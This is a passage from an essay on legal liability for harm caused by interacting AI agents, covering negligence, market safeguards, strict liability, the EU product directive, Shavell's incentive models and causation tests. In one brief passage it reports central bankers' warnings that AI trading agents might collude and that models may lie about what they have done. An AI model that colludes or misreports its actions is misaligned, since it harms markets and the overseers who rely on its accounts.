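Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose inferring human fault from how an AI system operates. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. If one chain's ordering agent had predicted that its order would empty the warehouse and had placed it anyway, that would be good evidence against the chain. But an agent that has no information about the other chain's trigger may not predict this. The missing order limit is better evidence, and finding it doesn't require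 looking inside the agent.

California's AB 316 rules out the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Suppose one company's agent passes a job to a second company's agent, which calls a third, and the combination injures someone. Each company can still argue that it could not have foreseen what the other two agents would do. For harm that emerges from an interaction between agents, this defence is more important than the one the statute rules out. Srinivasan notes that the deployer may not even know which agents took part, since the first agent can choose the others while it is working.

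A court might instead hold the platform operator liable, since it can see both sides and is often the only party able to test the systems together. However, courts are usually reluctant to make one party liable for failing to control others. Stock exchanges have extra protection in the United States. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that Nasdaq had acted as a regulator when it cancelled trades after a sudden price fall, and was therefore immune from an investor's suit over them. An agent marketplace with no regulatory role would have a weaker claim to immunity, though it could still argue that it owed no duty.

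### Why most trading losses fall outside negligence

Negligence law also usually doesn't compensate *pure economic loss*, meaning a financial loss that does not follow from injury or damage to property, even when the loss was foreseeable. The man whose shares sold at $16.20 suffered this kind of loss.

Negligence law can draw a sharp line between financial losses that follow from property damage and those that do not. In the English case of *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut a power cable to a factory that was melting metal in a furnace. The owner recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more melts while the power was off, even though the same mistake caused that loss.

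The usual reason for the rule is that financial losses spread without a natural limit. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Without the rule, if Waddell & Reed had been careless on 6 May 2010, thousands of sellers might have sued it, followed by people who had planned to borrow against their shares. Financial losses are also often transfers. The man's loss was mostly the buyer's gain, so making the firm repay him would have charged it more than the harm to society. And people can often protect themselves by contract, as B2C2 did through Quoine's promise that trades were irreversible.

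The last reason is weak for a small investor, who cannot negotiate with high-frequency traders he has never heard of. Courts make exceptions, mainly when the defendant has taken on responsibility towards the person who lost money, as a financial adviser does towards a client. Two trading firms whose programs interact on an exchange have taken on no such responsibility towards him. Abungu's proposal would not help him either, because it covers only personal injury. The drug shortage is different if a patient becomes seriously ill without the antibiotic, because her injury is physical, though she would still have to prove the other elements of negligence.

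### Rules that do not wait for a victim

Regulators can require precautions before anyone has been hurt. The US Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. These brokers must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size. To enforce the rule, the SEC has to show that a broker lacked adequate controls, but not that the broker could have foreseen a particular accident.

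The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more detailed. Firms must test their programs, including at twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. They must set limits on price, order size and the number of messages, watch trading as it happens, and be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading when prices move sharply. But the rules don't require a firm to test its program against its rivals' programs, so a program could pass every required test and still cause trouble when it trades alongside them.

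Price limits work even if nobody understands the interaction. Since 2013, US exchanges have kept trades in each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way during most of the day. If the average is $40, no trade can take place below $38. If the price stays at the limit for fifteen seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The price can still fall further after a pause, but a stop-loss order placed when the share was at $40 could not execute at $16.20 moments later.

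Such safeguards can also interact. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. With many shares paused, traders could not value the funds that held them. Some stopped buying the funds, and the funds' prices fell well below the value of their holdings. Each pause was triggered according to the rules, but together the pauses made it harder for the market to recover. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

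### Knight Capital and Citigroup

An accident at the US broker Knight Capital shows what these rules are good at. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new trading software on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. On 1 August an old piece of code on that server started up and kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to over four million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In its first case under the Market Access Rule, the SEC found that Knight had no adequate control to stop orders at the last point before they reached the market. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

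On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. Share prices across Europe fell briefly. The trader had dismissed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. In 2024 two UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in total, partly because it had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole order.

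In both cases a regulator could point to one firm, one error and a missing control, which was not possible in the flash crash. Waddell & Reed meant to sell all 75,000 contracts, and its program sent them in ordinary amounts, so a control designed to catch mistakes would probably have let them through. A rule against selling without regard to price might have worked, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

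The money from fines also doesn't normally go to the victims. A safety rule can help a victim in court, though, because in many US states breaking one counts as negligence in itself if the rule was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. Someone with a pure economic loss usually still needs a separate legal basis for a claim.

### The Bank of England in 2026

The Bank of England maintained for years that its existing rules were adequate for AI, but it has begun to consider new ones. In her speech *Agents of change*, Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents could make a stressed market more volatile if they all respond to the same trigger in a similar way. She thought that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous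 agents and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to check everything an agent does. Seers's Reuters article, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible shift in the Bank's approach.

Breeden's suggestions go beyond controls inside each firm. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features make agents follow one another. It is also asking whether markets need something like a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These measures suit emergent interactions better than the Market Access Rule, because someone would be watching how the programs behave together.

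A large trading firm in London would now find it hard to claim that it had never heard of dangers such as collusion between AI trading agents. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that these agents could collude or worsen volatility (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he repeated his earlier warning and added that the agents could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee's assessment that month considered agents that interact across different institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

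### Naming someone in advance

Both officials also want a person to be responsible. In his 2024 speech, Hall warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if an AI system went wrong, as Global Trading reported. Breeden, answering questions after her speech, compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done, and said a human must take responsibility for the model. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported her remarks in *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*.

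This person risks becoming a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The safety driver in the Uber case, who alone carried criminal liability, fits this description fairly well, even though she had been negligent.

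A Citigroup trader typed the wrong figure and dismissed the warnings. The regulators fined the bank for having a system that let one person do that, though they could easily have blamed the trader instead.

Under British law, regulators can penalise a senior manager at a bank for a breach in her area only if she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. This makes it fairer to name her in advance, provided she also has the authority to stop the program and enough information to know when she should. A head of trading could then answer for a faulty kill switch or a lack of price limits, but not for a whole crash like that of 6 May.

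Naming one person responsible for each model still doesn't cover emergent interactions, which involve several models and may happen while all of them are working properly. Someone at the exchange would have to be responsible for watching the models together, with the power to halt trading before knowing which firm, if any, is at fault.

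## Strict liability

The woman in the wheelchair can win a negligence claim only if she can say what the robot firms should have done differently. She would not have to do so under strict liability. But several of the main strict liability rules still excuse defendants who could not have foreseen the kind of harm they caused, so strict liability may not help her if nobody could have predicted her injury.

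### The solvent under the tannery

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands had a reservoir built for his mill, and the water burst through an abandoned mine shaft into Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. The House of Lords held Rylands liable even though he was not at fault. In Mr Justice Blackburn's classic statement of the rule, anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Later judges confined the rule to unusual uses of land.

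A case about a tannery near Cambridge tested how strict the rule is. Until 1976 the tannery's workers regularly spilled small amounts of a degreasing solvent on the concrete floor. Anyone would have expected it to evaporate, but at least 3,200 litres sank into the chalk below. The solvent collected in pools about 50 metres down and slowly dissolved into groundwater flowing towards a borehole 1.3 miles away. The local water company bought the borehole in 1976, after tests had found nothing wrong. In 1983 a chemist at the laboratory that tested the company's water found the solvent in his tap water at home. Nobody established that the water was dangerous, but new rules based on a European directive made it unlawful for the company to supply it.

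In *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993), the House of Lords reversed a Court of Appeal decision that had awarded the water company just over £1 million. Lord Goff thought that storing large quantities of chemicals was almost a classic example of an unusual use of land. But he held that a defendant is liable only if the type of damage was foreseeable, and the only harm a supervisor could have foreseen from a spill was that the fumes might overcome somebody. The English rule therefore makes owners liable for the escape of a known danger even if they did everything possible to contain it, but not for a danger they could not have known about.

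The solvent was still seeping out when the case reached the House of Lords, and by then its effects were known. Lord Goff declined to hold the tannery liable for this later damage either, because the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control. The owner of a program can usually switch it off, so a pharmacy chain that learned about the drug shortage and left its ordering rule unchanged could not use the same defence.

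This English rule would rarely apply to software anyway, because it requires something to escape from land the defendant controls. Lord Goff preferred to leave wider strict liability for dangerous operations to Parliament, which can list the activities in advance so that the people who carry them on know whether they are strictly liable.

### Common activities in American law

American courts apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting. The usual test comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

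Emergent interactions between AI systems can cause harm even when everyone is careful, which fits one part of the test for strict liability. But the test also requires that someone could have foreseen the risk, and it excludes losses like those in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 because they were not physical.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon excludes much more. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), the legal economist Steven Shavell points out that even a single company's activity can count as common if it is pervasive, like a network of gas pipes. Courts have found dams, crop irrigation and firework displays to be common activities. Shavell looked for the same requirement in many other countries and did not find it. He considers it a mistake because if strict liability makes sense when only one person in town does something dangerous,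 it makes just as much sense when a hundred people do it.

His objection is even stronger for programs that interact, because the number of possible bad pairings grows much faster than the number of programs. Ten programs can form 45 different pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. The American rule would withdraw strict liability as programs became common, which is when victims would need it most.

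French law imposes strict liability much more broadly. In a leading case from 1930, a department store's delivery truck hit a girl, and the court held the store liable although nobody could show that the driver had been careless. French courts apply this rule to harm done by nearly any "thing" under a person's control. A pavement robot is clearly a thing, but a pricing program may not be, because the word covers physical objects.

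### The European directive on defective products

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. It covers AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet, and makes their developers liable as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

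A victim does not have to prove negligence, but must show that the product was *defective*, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court must consider how other products might affect that product, but only if the effects were reasonably foreseeable and the products were likely to be used together.

Suppose an elderly man has an automatic window that opens when the air is damp, and a controller that turns off the heating when a window is open. One winter night the window opens after his bath, and the heating goes off. As the room cools, its relative humidity stays high, so the window never closes. By morning he has hypothermia. Each device did what its maker intended, but each maker could have foreseen that some customers would own both kinds. The man therefore has a good chance of showing that at least one device was defective.

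The makers could still try the *development-risk defence*. A manufacturer escapes liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective and refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a small firm cannot rely on its own ignorance. The two makers here would probably fail, since an engineer could have found the defect by observing both devices in the same room. The defence would probably succeed if no known test could have revealed the interaction, and the victim would then be in the same position as the water company.

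The defence is less clear when the missing knowledge is another firm's secret, because the directive does not specify whether a rival's private code counts as accessible knowledge. Anyone can buy a window controller and test it, but a rival's trading agent is not for sale. The defence may also expire if the maker can still send updates. The product then remains within the maker's control, so the defence may no longer cover a defect that researchers learn to detect two years after the sale.

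According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to rejecting unpredictability as an excuse. It helps the victim of a robot that learns something dangerous, but it helps less when two products cause harm by interacting and neither has learned anything. It also leaves the development-risk defence in place. Member states may remove that defence for particular kinds of products if the public interest justifies it, so the same accident could lead to compensation in one country and none in another.

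The directive does make the victim's case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

People can claim under the directive only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, loss of data that they do not use professionally, and financial losses that follow from these, such as wages lost after an injury. The preamble states that pure economic loss should not by itself lead to liability, so the man who lost $4,760 in the flash crash would get nothing, as in negligence. Companies cannot claim at all, which also excludes a trading firm like B2C2.

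The directive doesn't cover most deployers either, because it mainly makes manufacturers and importers liable. A firm that writes a program for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and so may one that substantially modifies a product. An online platform can be liable if it makes a product look like its own and fails to identify a supplier within a month. That rule is meant for shops, so it would not make an exchange or marketplace liable merely because two agents interacted there.

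### Proposals in Europe and the United States

In 2020 the European Parliament asked for something closer to full strict liability, under which operators of high-risk AI systems would have had to pay for harm regardless of fault. Payments would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. The European Commission proposed a milder AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a firm's fault had led to what the AI did. Because the directive still required fault, it would have done little for people harmed by an interaction between two firms' systems when both firms had been careful. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

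Later in 2025 the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, in a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, again recommended strict liability for high-risk AI. He wanted the law to identify one operator for the victim to sue, so that she would not have to work out which firm had caused what. This is appealing when several companies build and run a single system, but if two systems met by chance, there would still be two operators.

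In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Senator Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about them. If Congress does not pass these bills by early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

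A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would make developers pay for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI, even if the developer had been careful. However, it would apply only if the AI's conduct would be negligent or intentionally harmful in a human, so it can miss harms from emergent interactions. For example, each of the two pavement robots only waited for an obstacle to move, which would not be negligent in a person.

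### Too much of a careful activity

Lawmakers might still want liability without any test of foreseeability. One argument for it is that those who profit from a risk should bear its costs. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) adds an economic argument, that negligence law gives people a reason to be careful each time they do something but no reason to do it less often.

Suppose a firm takes all due care with its delivery robots, but each trip still causes an average of 40 cents in injuries. A late-night trip would earn the firm 25 cents before counting those injuries. Under negligence, the firm makes the trip because a careful firm doesn't pay for the injuries. Under strict liability, the trip would lose 15 cents, so the firm doesn't make it. For trips that remain worthwhile, the firm adds the cost of injuries to its delivery fee, and customers order a little less. Both changes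 reduce the number of trips, and therefore the number of injuries.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court would never check. Shavell's later article describes a construction firm deciding whether to replace an old crane. A victim would find it hard to prove that the firm needed a newer one, so negligence law gives the firm little reason to buy it. A firm that must pay for every accident will buy the crane if it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. Similarly, a court would struggle to judge how many hours a trading firm should spend studying its rivals' behaviour, but a firm that expects to pay for any harm it causes can decide for itself.

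Under strict liability, people who know they will be compensated have less reason to limit their own exposure. In Shavell's example, drivers make the right number of trips under this rule, but pedestrians walk too much, because they are compensated as long as they walk carefully. Which rule is better therefore depends partly on whose activity it is more important to limit. Victims' incentives matter less for a passer-by, who can do almost nothing about two robots on a pavement, than for an investor, who can choose what kind of order to place.

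### Dangers that nobody has imagined

Strict liability influences behavior through what people expect to pay. A firm weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent, as in Learned Hand's formula. The firm leaves out any danger that has never occurred to anyone there, even if it would have to pay a billion dollars for the harm. Liability therefore cannot make anyone guard against a specific danger that nobody can imagine.

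It can, however, reward people for looking for dangers. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its purchasing agent will combine badly with agents already on a marketplace, causing a loss of $1 million to others. A redesign that prevents this costs $150,000. A trial that reveals whether the problem exists costs $30,000. If the firm is strictly liable, its choices look like this:

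| Choice | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|
| Deploy and hope for the best | 10% × $1,000,000 = $100,000 |
| Redesign without testing | $150,000 |
| Test, and redesign only if necessary | $30,000 + 10% × $150,000 = $45,000 |

The trial is the cheapest choice, and it stays cheaper than going ahead without one as long as the firm thinks the chance of a problem is above about 3.5 per cent. Under negligence, the firm may prefer not to investigate. If a court would excuse it for not knowing about the risk, it would owe nothing for the harm, while running the trial costs $30,000 and might oblige it to redesign. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell finds that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about risks. Under negligence, the incentive depends on whether courts also judge the decision not to investigate.

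A development-risk defence weakens this incentive. A manufacturer still has a reason to look for risks that current science can detect, but it has less reason to pay for research that would advance the science, since the findings could defeat its defence.

A firm can also spend money on safety without foreseeing a specific danger. If one in fifty agent deployments has caused unexpected harm, a strictly liable firm can budget for the next incident and add general safeguards, such as spending limits and an off switch. This requires a record of past incidents, so it works worst for the first firms to try something new.

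### When the harm needs two

Two greenhouse firms share a power line. Each wants to use a program that switches on its lamps when electricity is cheap, which would save the firm $30,000 a year. One program alone does no harm, but the two together would occasionally overload the line and damage appliances in nearby homes, costing the residents a total of $40,000 a year on average. The table gives the yearly results in thousands of dollars.

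| Programs running | Gain to everyone together | Each running firm's gain if the firms split the loss | Each running firm's gain if each pays the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| One | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 60 − 40 = 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 40 = −10 |

It is best for only one firm to run its program. But if a court divides the loss equally, both firms will run theirs, because each gains at least 10 by doing so, whatever the other does. Strict liability with an equal split therefore compensates every resident but leads to too much of the activity.

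Charging each firm the full 40 corrects this. A firm that starts its program while the other's is running adds 40 to the harm, so it should join only if it gains more than 40. Here the second firm would lose 10 by joining, so it stays out. If each program saved 50, both firms would run their programs under this rule, which would also be the best outcome, since 100 − 40 is more than 50. An equal split charges each firm only 20, so it gives the wrong result whenever each firm's gain is between 20 and 40.

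Shavell found the same problem between a driver and a pedestrian. For both to choose the right amount of driving and walking, each would have to bear the whole loss. He proved that no liability rule based only on how careful they were and how much harm occurred can achieve this, because the pedestrian receives what the driver pays.

Full charging is possible with two firms and an outside victim, but the firms then pay more than the victims need. If both programs run, the firms together pay 80 for a harm of 40. Residents who received all of it would profit when their appliances broke, and might stop unplugging them during storms. They should get 40, and the other 40 has to go elsewhere, perhaps to the state. That second 40 works like a fine, although neither firm has done anything wrong. Ordinary tort law does not provide for such a payment, because a victim normally recovers a loss only once.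 If the rule works perfectly, the second firm never starts its program, so neither firm pays anything.

The second firm also has to know that the first is running. Suppose both must decide at the same time, and neither can guess what the other will do. If each runs its program with a probability of three-quarters, the expected charge is three-quarters of 40, which cancels the gain of 30, so neither firm can do better by changing its decision. Both programs then run together 9 times out of 16. The average gain to everyone combined is 22.5, only slightly more than the 20 from an equal split. A public register of programs on the line would do more good than a larger charge.

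Order of arrival is also a poor way to choose which firm should run its program. If the second firm would save 35 and the first only 30, the second should replace the first, but the charge keeps the second out. The second firm could offer the first 32 to stop, which would leave both better off, but they would have to know about each other and about the harm. If nobody had foreseen the overload, both would have installed their programs under any rule, and charging them 80 afterwards would only have transferred money.

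### Developer, deployer or platform operator

A legislature that wants strict liability has to decide who bears it. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of tort law, argued in 1970 that, apart from doing justice, tort law should minimise the total cost of accidents. This includes the harm itself and the costs of preventing it, spreading losses through insurance, and running the system, according to FindLaw's summary of his approach. His approach suggests placing liability on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

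Suppose 40 pharmacy chains buy from the wholesaler. Adding an order limit to each chain's program would cost $300, or $12,000 in total, while the wholesaler could limit every customer's orders for $2,000. The wholesaler is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even if each chain's program is the more obvious cause of the shortage. If the wholesaler must pay for shortages, it will set the limit, and chains that need a higher one can negotiate.

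It is hard to say who could have prevented an unpredictable harm most cheaply, because nobody knew what to prevent. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed a version of the test that suits such harm better, in which a court asks which party was in the best position to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A party can meet this test without having known about the danger, if it was better placed than the others to find out.

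The *developer* knows most about how its system works and can change every copy with one update. If two agents built on the same model interact badly, the developer can test them against each other. It knows much less about where deployers will use its system, or which other companies' agents the system will interact with. A developer that sold a general ordering program to the second pharmacy chain would not have chosen the trigger of 400.

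The *deployer* chose that trigger and also decides what the system may spend, when a person checks its work and whether to use it at all. That makes it the party whose level of activity strict liability is meant to control. But many deployers are small, and a shop with one employee can't investigate a rival's software.

The *platform operator* can see both sides of an interaction, set limits for everyone and stop the interaction while it is happening. It can also pass the cost on to riskier participants by charging them higher fees. No trader could have imposed the CME's five-second pause, which probably stopped the fall in futures prices on 6 May. However, an operator that had to pay for every loss on its platform might exclude newcomers or stop trading whenever prices moved. Interactions on a pavement have no platform operator, unless the city counts as one.

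If an operator sets the rules of the interaction, this reasoning favours making it pay first for harm that comes from the combination. The deployers would come next, since each at least decided to put a system there, and they could seek money from a developer whose product had a hidden fault. This order might be wrong in particular cases, but a court that applied a simple strict rule would not have to reconstruct what each party could have foreseen or prevented cheaply. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of a 1980 article by the economist Mario Rizzo, the efficiency that negligence law aims at is impossible to achieve in a changing world, which makes strict liability preferable.

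A different proposal makes many parties liable at once. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) argue that responsibility for developing, deploying and using a complex technology overlaps because these are not really separate stages. They suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless they can prove that they owed no duty of care. They also want partial duties, such as a duty to report a problem without having to solve it. Such a duty suits a marketplace where a deployer notices odd behaviour between two other firms' agents. But Custers and colleagues also describe cases in which several parties are liable and all escape by blaming one another. A long list of presumed defendants could make this worse unless the victim can collect from any of them.

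### Weil's case for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability mainly for *frontier AI*, the most capable systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing them with blasting and with keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, the neighbour can claim compensation however good the fence was. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two shortcomings of current American law. It usually requires proof of negligence, and it limits *punitive damages*, the extra money courts can make a defendant pay beyond the victim's loss.

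Weil wants these damages because liability cannot deal directly with the worst outcomes. A developer whose AI system caused a trillion-dollar loss would go bankrupt long before paying for it, so the threat of having to pay has little effect. Weil would charge developers for this risk when they cause smaller accidents that they can pay for.

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, which nobody could pay, and a 2 per cent chance of causing a minor accident. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 million. If the developer must pay $50 million in punitive damages for the minor accident, on top of compensation, its expected punitive payment is 2 per cent of that, or $1 million. The developer then has the same reason to remove the fault as it would if it could pay for the catastrophe.

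Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of something that has never happened. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the correct sum is $5 billion. A jury would have to choose between these figures based on conflicting expert opinion.

The discussion of Weil's article raised a second difficulty, which is that developers might work hard to eliminate small accidents, which serve as warnings, but do little to prevent a catastrophe. Weil accepts that this could happen, and proposes setting the highest damages for the small accidents that developers can best prevent by also reducing the risk of catastrophe. Damages might therefore be high if a trading agent lost a customer's savings by ignoring an instruction, but not if it lost them by misreading a decimal point.

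In addition to lawsuits, Weil proposes compulsory insurance and paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund (*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In a 2026 talk at Harvard College, he argued that the required insurance should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the basic problem of developers putting other people at risk. Liability also doesn't require officials to know the right precaution in advance, which matters for emergent interactions, where a regulator may know as little as the firms do.

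His proposals fit some interactions better than others. Two highly capable agents that together damage a hospital's computers are close to the cases he has in mind. The tiger analogy gives no reason to treat the booksellers' pricing rules or the pharmacy chains' order triggers as abnormally dangerous. Part of his reasoning does apply to the greenhouse example, where the extra 40 is also a payment beyond the victims' loss, and its size depends on the incentive it gives rather than on how badly anyone behaved.

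### Useful programs and empty companies

Shavell argues that the usual objection to strict liability, that it has a "chilling effect" on innovation, does not justify confining it to uncommon activities. In his framework, if a firm gives up an activity because it would have to pay for the harm, the activity was not worth its cost.

That reasoning is sound if the firm receives all the benefits. Suppose a program is worth 30 to the firm that runs it and 25 to people who pay nothing for it, and causes an expected harm of 40. The program would produce a net gain of 15, but a strictly liable firm would lose 10 and switch it off. New technologies often benefit people who never pay the inventor, so the objection has some force, but it supports subsidising useful research more than it supports leaving victims to bear the losses. A subsidy of 15 would keep the program running, and the firm would still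 compensate the victims.

Strict liability gives a firm too little reason to take precautions if the firm could not pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives this as one reason to use safety regulation instead of liability. Suppose a company with $2 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 million in damage. A precaution costing $30,000 would halve that chance. It would save other people $250,000 on average, but it would save the company only $10,000 in expected payments, because the company can never lose more than $2 million. The company will not take the precaution, and raising the damages to $500 million would not change that.

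Firms can also deliberately limit the assets available to pay damages. A large trading firm could put each of its agents in a separate company that owns almost nothing, and let that company go bankrupt after an accident. Courts sometimes hold the parent firm liable anyway, but usually only if there was some abuse. Lawmakers can require a company to have minimum assets or insurance before it deploys an agent. If a platform operator has to pay when a participant cannot, it also has a reason to check that participants can pay.

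## Dividing a loss among systems that caused it together

A violin restorer rents two storerooms in a market hall. The landlord's program turns off the ventilation on nights when electricity is expensive. A florist next to the first storeroom uses a program that mists the flowers overnight, and a bakery next to the second uses one that steams the dough. The damp does no harm while the ventilation is on. One night all three programs act at once, and by morning the florist's mist has ruined $60,000 worth of violins in the first storeroom and the bakery's steam has ruined another $60,000 worth in the second.

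Even if the law makes all three businesses strictly liable, someone still has to decide how much each one pays. A court would first ask whether each business caused the loss.

### Taking one party away

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened *but for* what the defendant did. As Lord Phillips explained in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about asbestos, the claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened otherwise.

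In the market hall, all three businesses count as causes. No violins would have been ruined if the ventilation had stayed on, so removing the landlord's program saves $120,000. Removing either the florist's program or the bakery's saves $60,000. These three savings add up to $240,000, twice the actual loss, because each room's loss took two businesses to cause and is counted in full against both. The restorer is a cause too, since he would still have his violins if he had rented rooms elsewhere.

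In other cases the but-for test finds no cause at all. Suppose a block of flats has a delivery-drone shelf that can hold 10 kilograms, and a loaded drone weighs 6. Three drones from different firms land on it together, and the shelf falls on a tenant. If any one of them had been absent, the other two would still have weighed 12 kilograms and brought the shelf down, so each firm can truthfully say that its drone made no difference.

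Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, argue that such cases are not rare. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn a house, though either fire would have been enough. Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the harm in more detail. They might say, for example, that the shelf would not have fallen *under 18 kilograms* without all three drones. Wright and Puppe object that anything can become a cause this way if someone adds it to the description, even the hat the injured person was wearing.

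The but-for test also requires a guess about what would have happened instead. Wright and Puppe ask how fast a driver who was ten miles an hour over the limit would otherwise have been going, or whether he would have been playing golf. Similarly, without its 9 per cent program, Waddell & Reed might have sold nothing on 6 May 2010, or it might have sold just as much but far more slowly. Estimates of the harm it caused could differ a lot depending on the alternative chosen.

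### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Wright and Puppe's solution is the weak test of causation that Porter and colleagues use for AI. Both booksellers passed it. Hart and Honoré set out the idea in 1959, and Wright named it the NESS test (*necessary element of a sufficient set*) in 1985. The test starts with a set of conditions that were all present and together were enough to produce the harm. A condition in the set is a cause if the set would not have been enough without it.

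Two drones and a weak shelf make a sufficient set. Without the first drone, only 6 kilograms are left in that set and the shelf holds, so the first drone is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second and third. A fourth drone that arrives just after the shelf falls is not a cause, because it was never on the shelf.

The test also works for crowds. *The law of causation*, a legal commentary, describes an example by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton in which twenty people push a bus over a cliff, though thirteen would have been enough. The UK Supreme Court used the example in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), which concerned whether insurers had to pay businesses for losses from the pandemic. The judges treated each individual case of Covid as an equally effective cause of the government's restrictions. Many of the sellers on 6 May were perhaps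 in a similar position, since the price might still have fallen if any one of them had not sold.

Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that courts using such sets may find causation where a defendant's conduct was neither necessary for the harm nor enough to produce it. That is true of each drone, yet it would be odd to say that none of them brought the shelf down. Someone who sold a single contract on 6 May may also belong to some sufficient set, and Weigand's warning is more persuasive in that case. But causing a harm and having to pay for it are separate matters, as Wright (2021) emphasises in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*.

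Applying the NESS test still requires knowing which sets of conditions would have been enough to cause the harm. For the shelf this takes simple arithmetic, but nobody knows which traders' orders on 6 May would have been enough to cause the crash.

### When the victim cannot prove who did what

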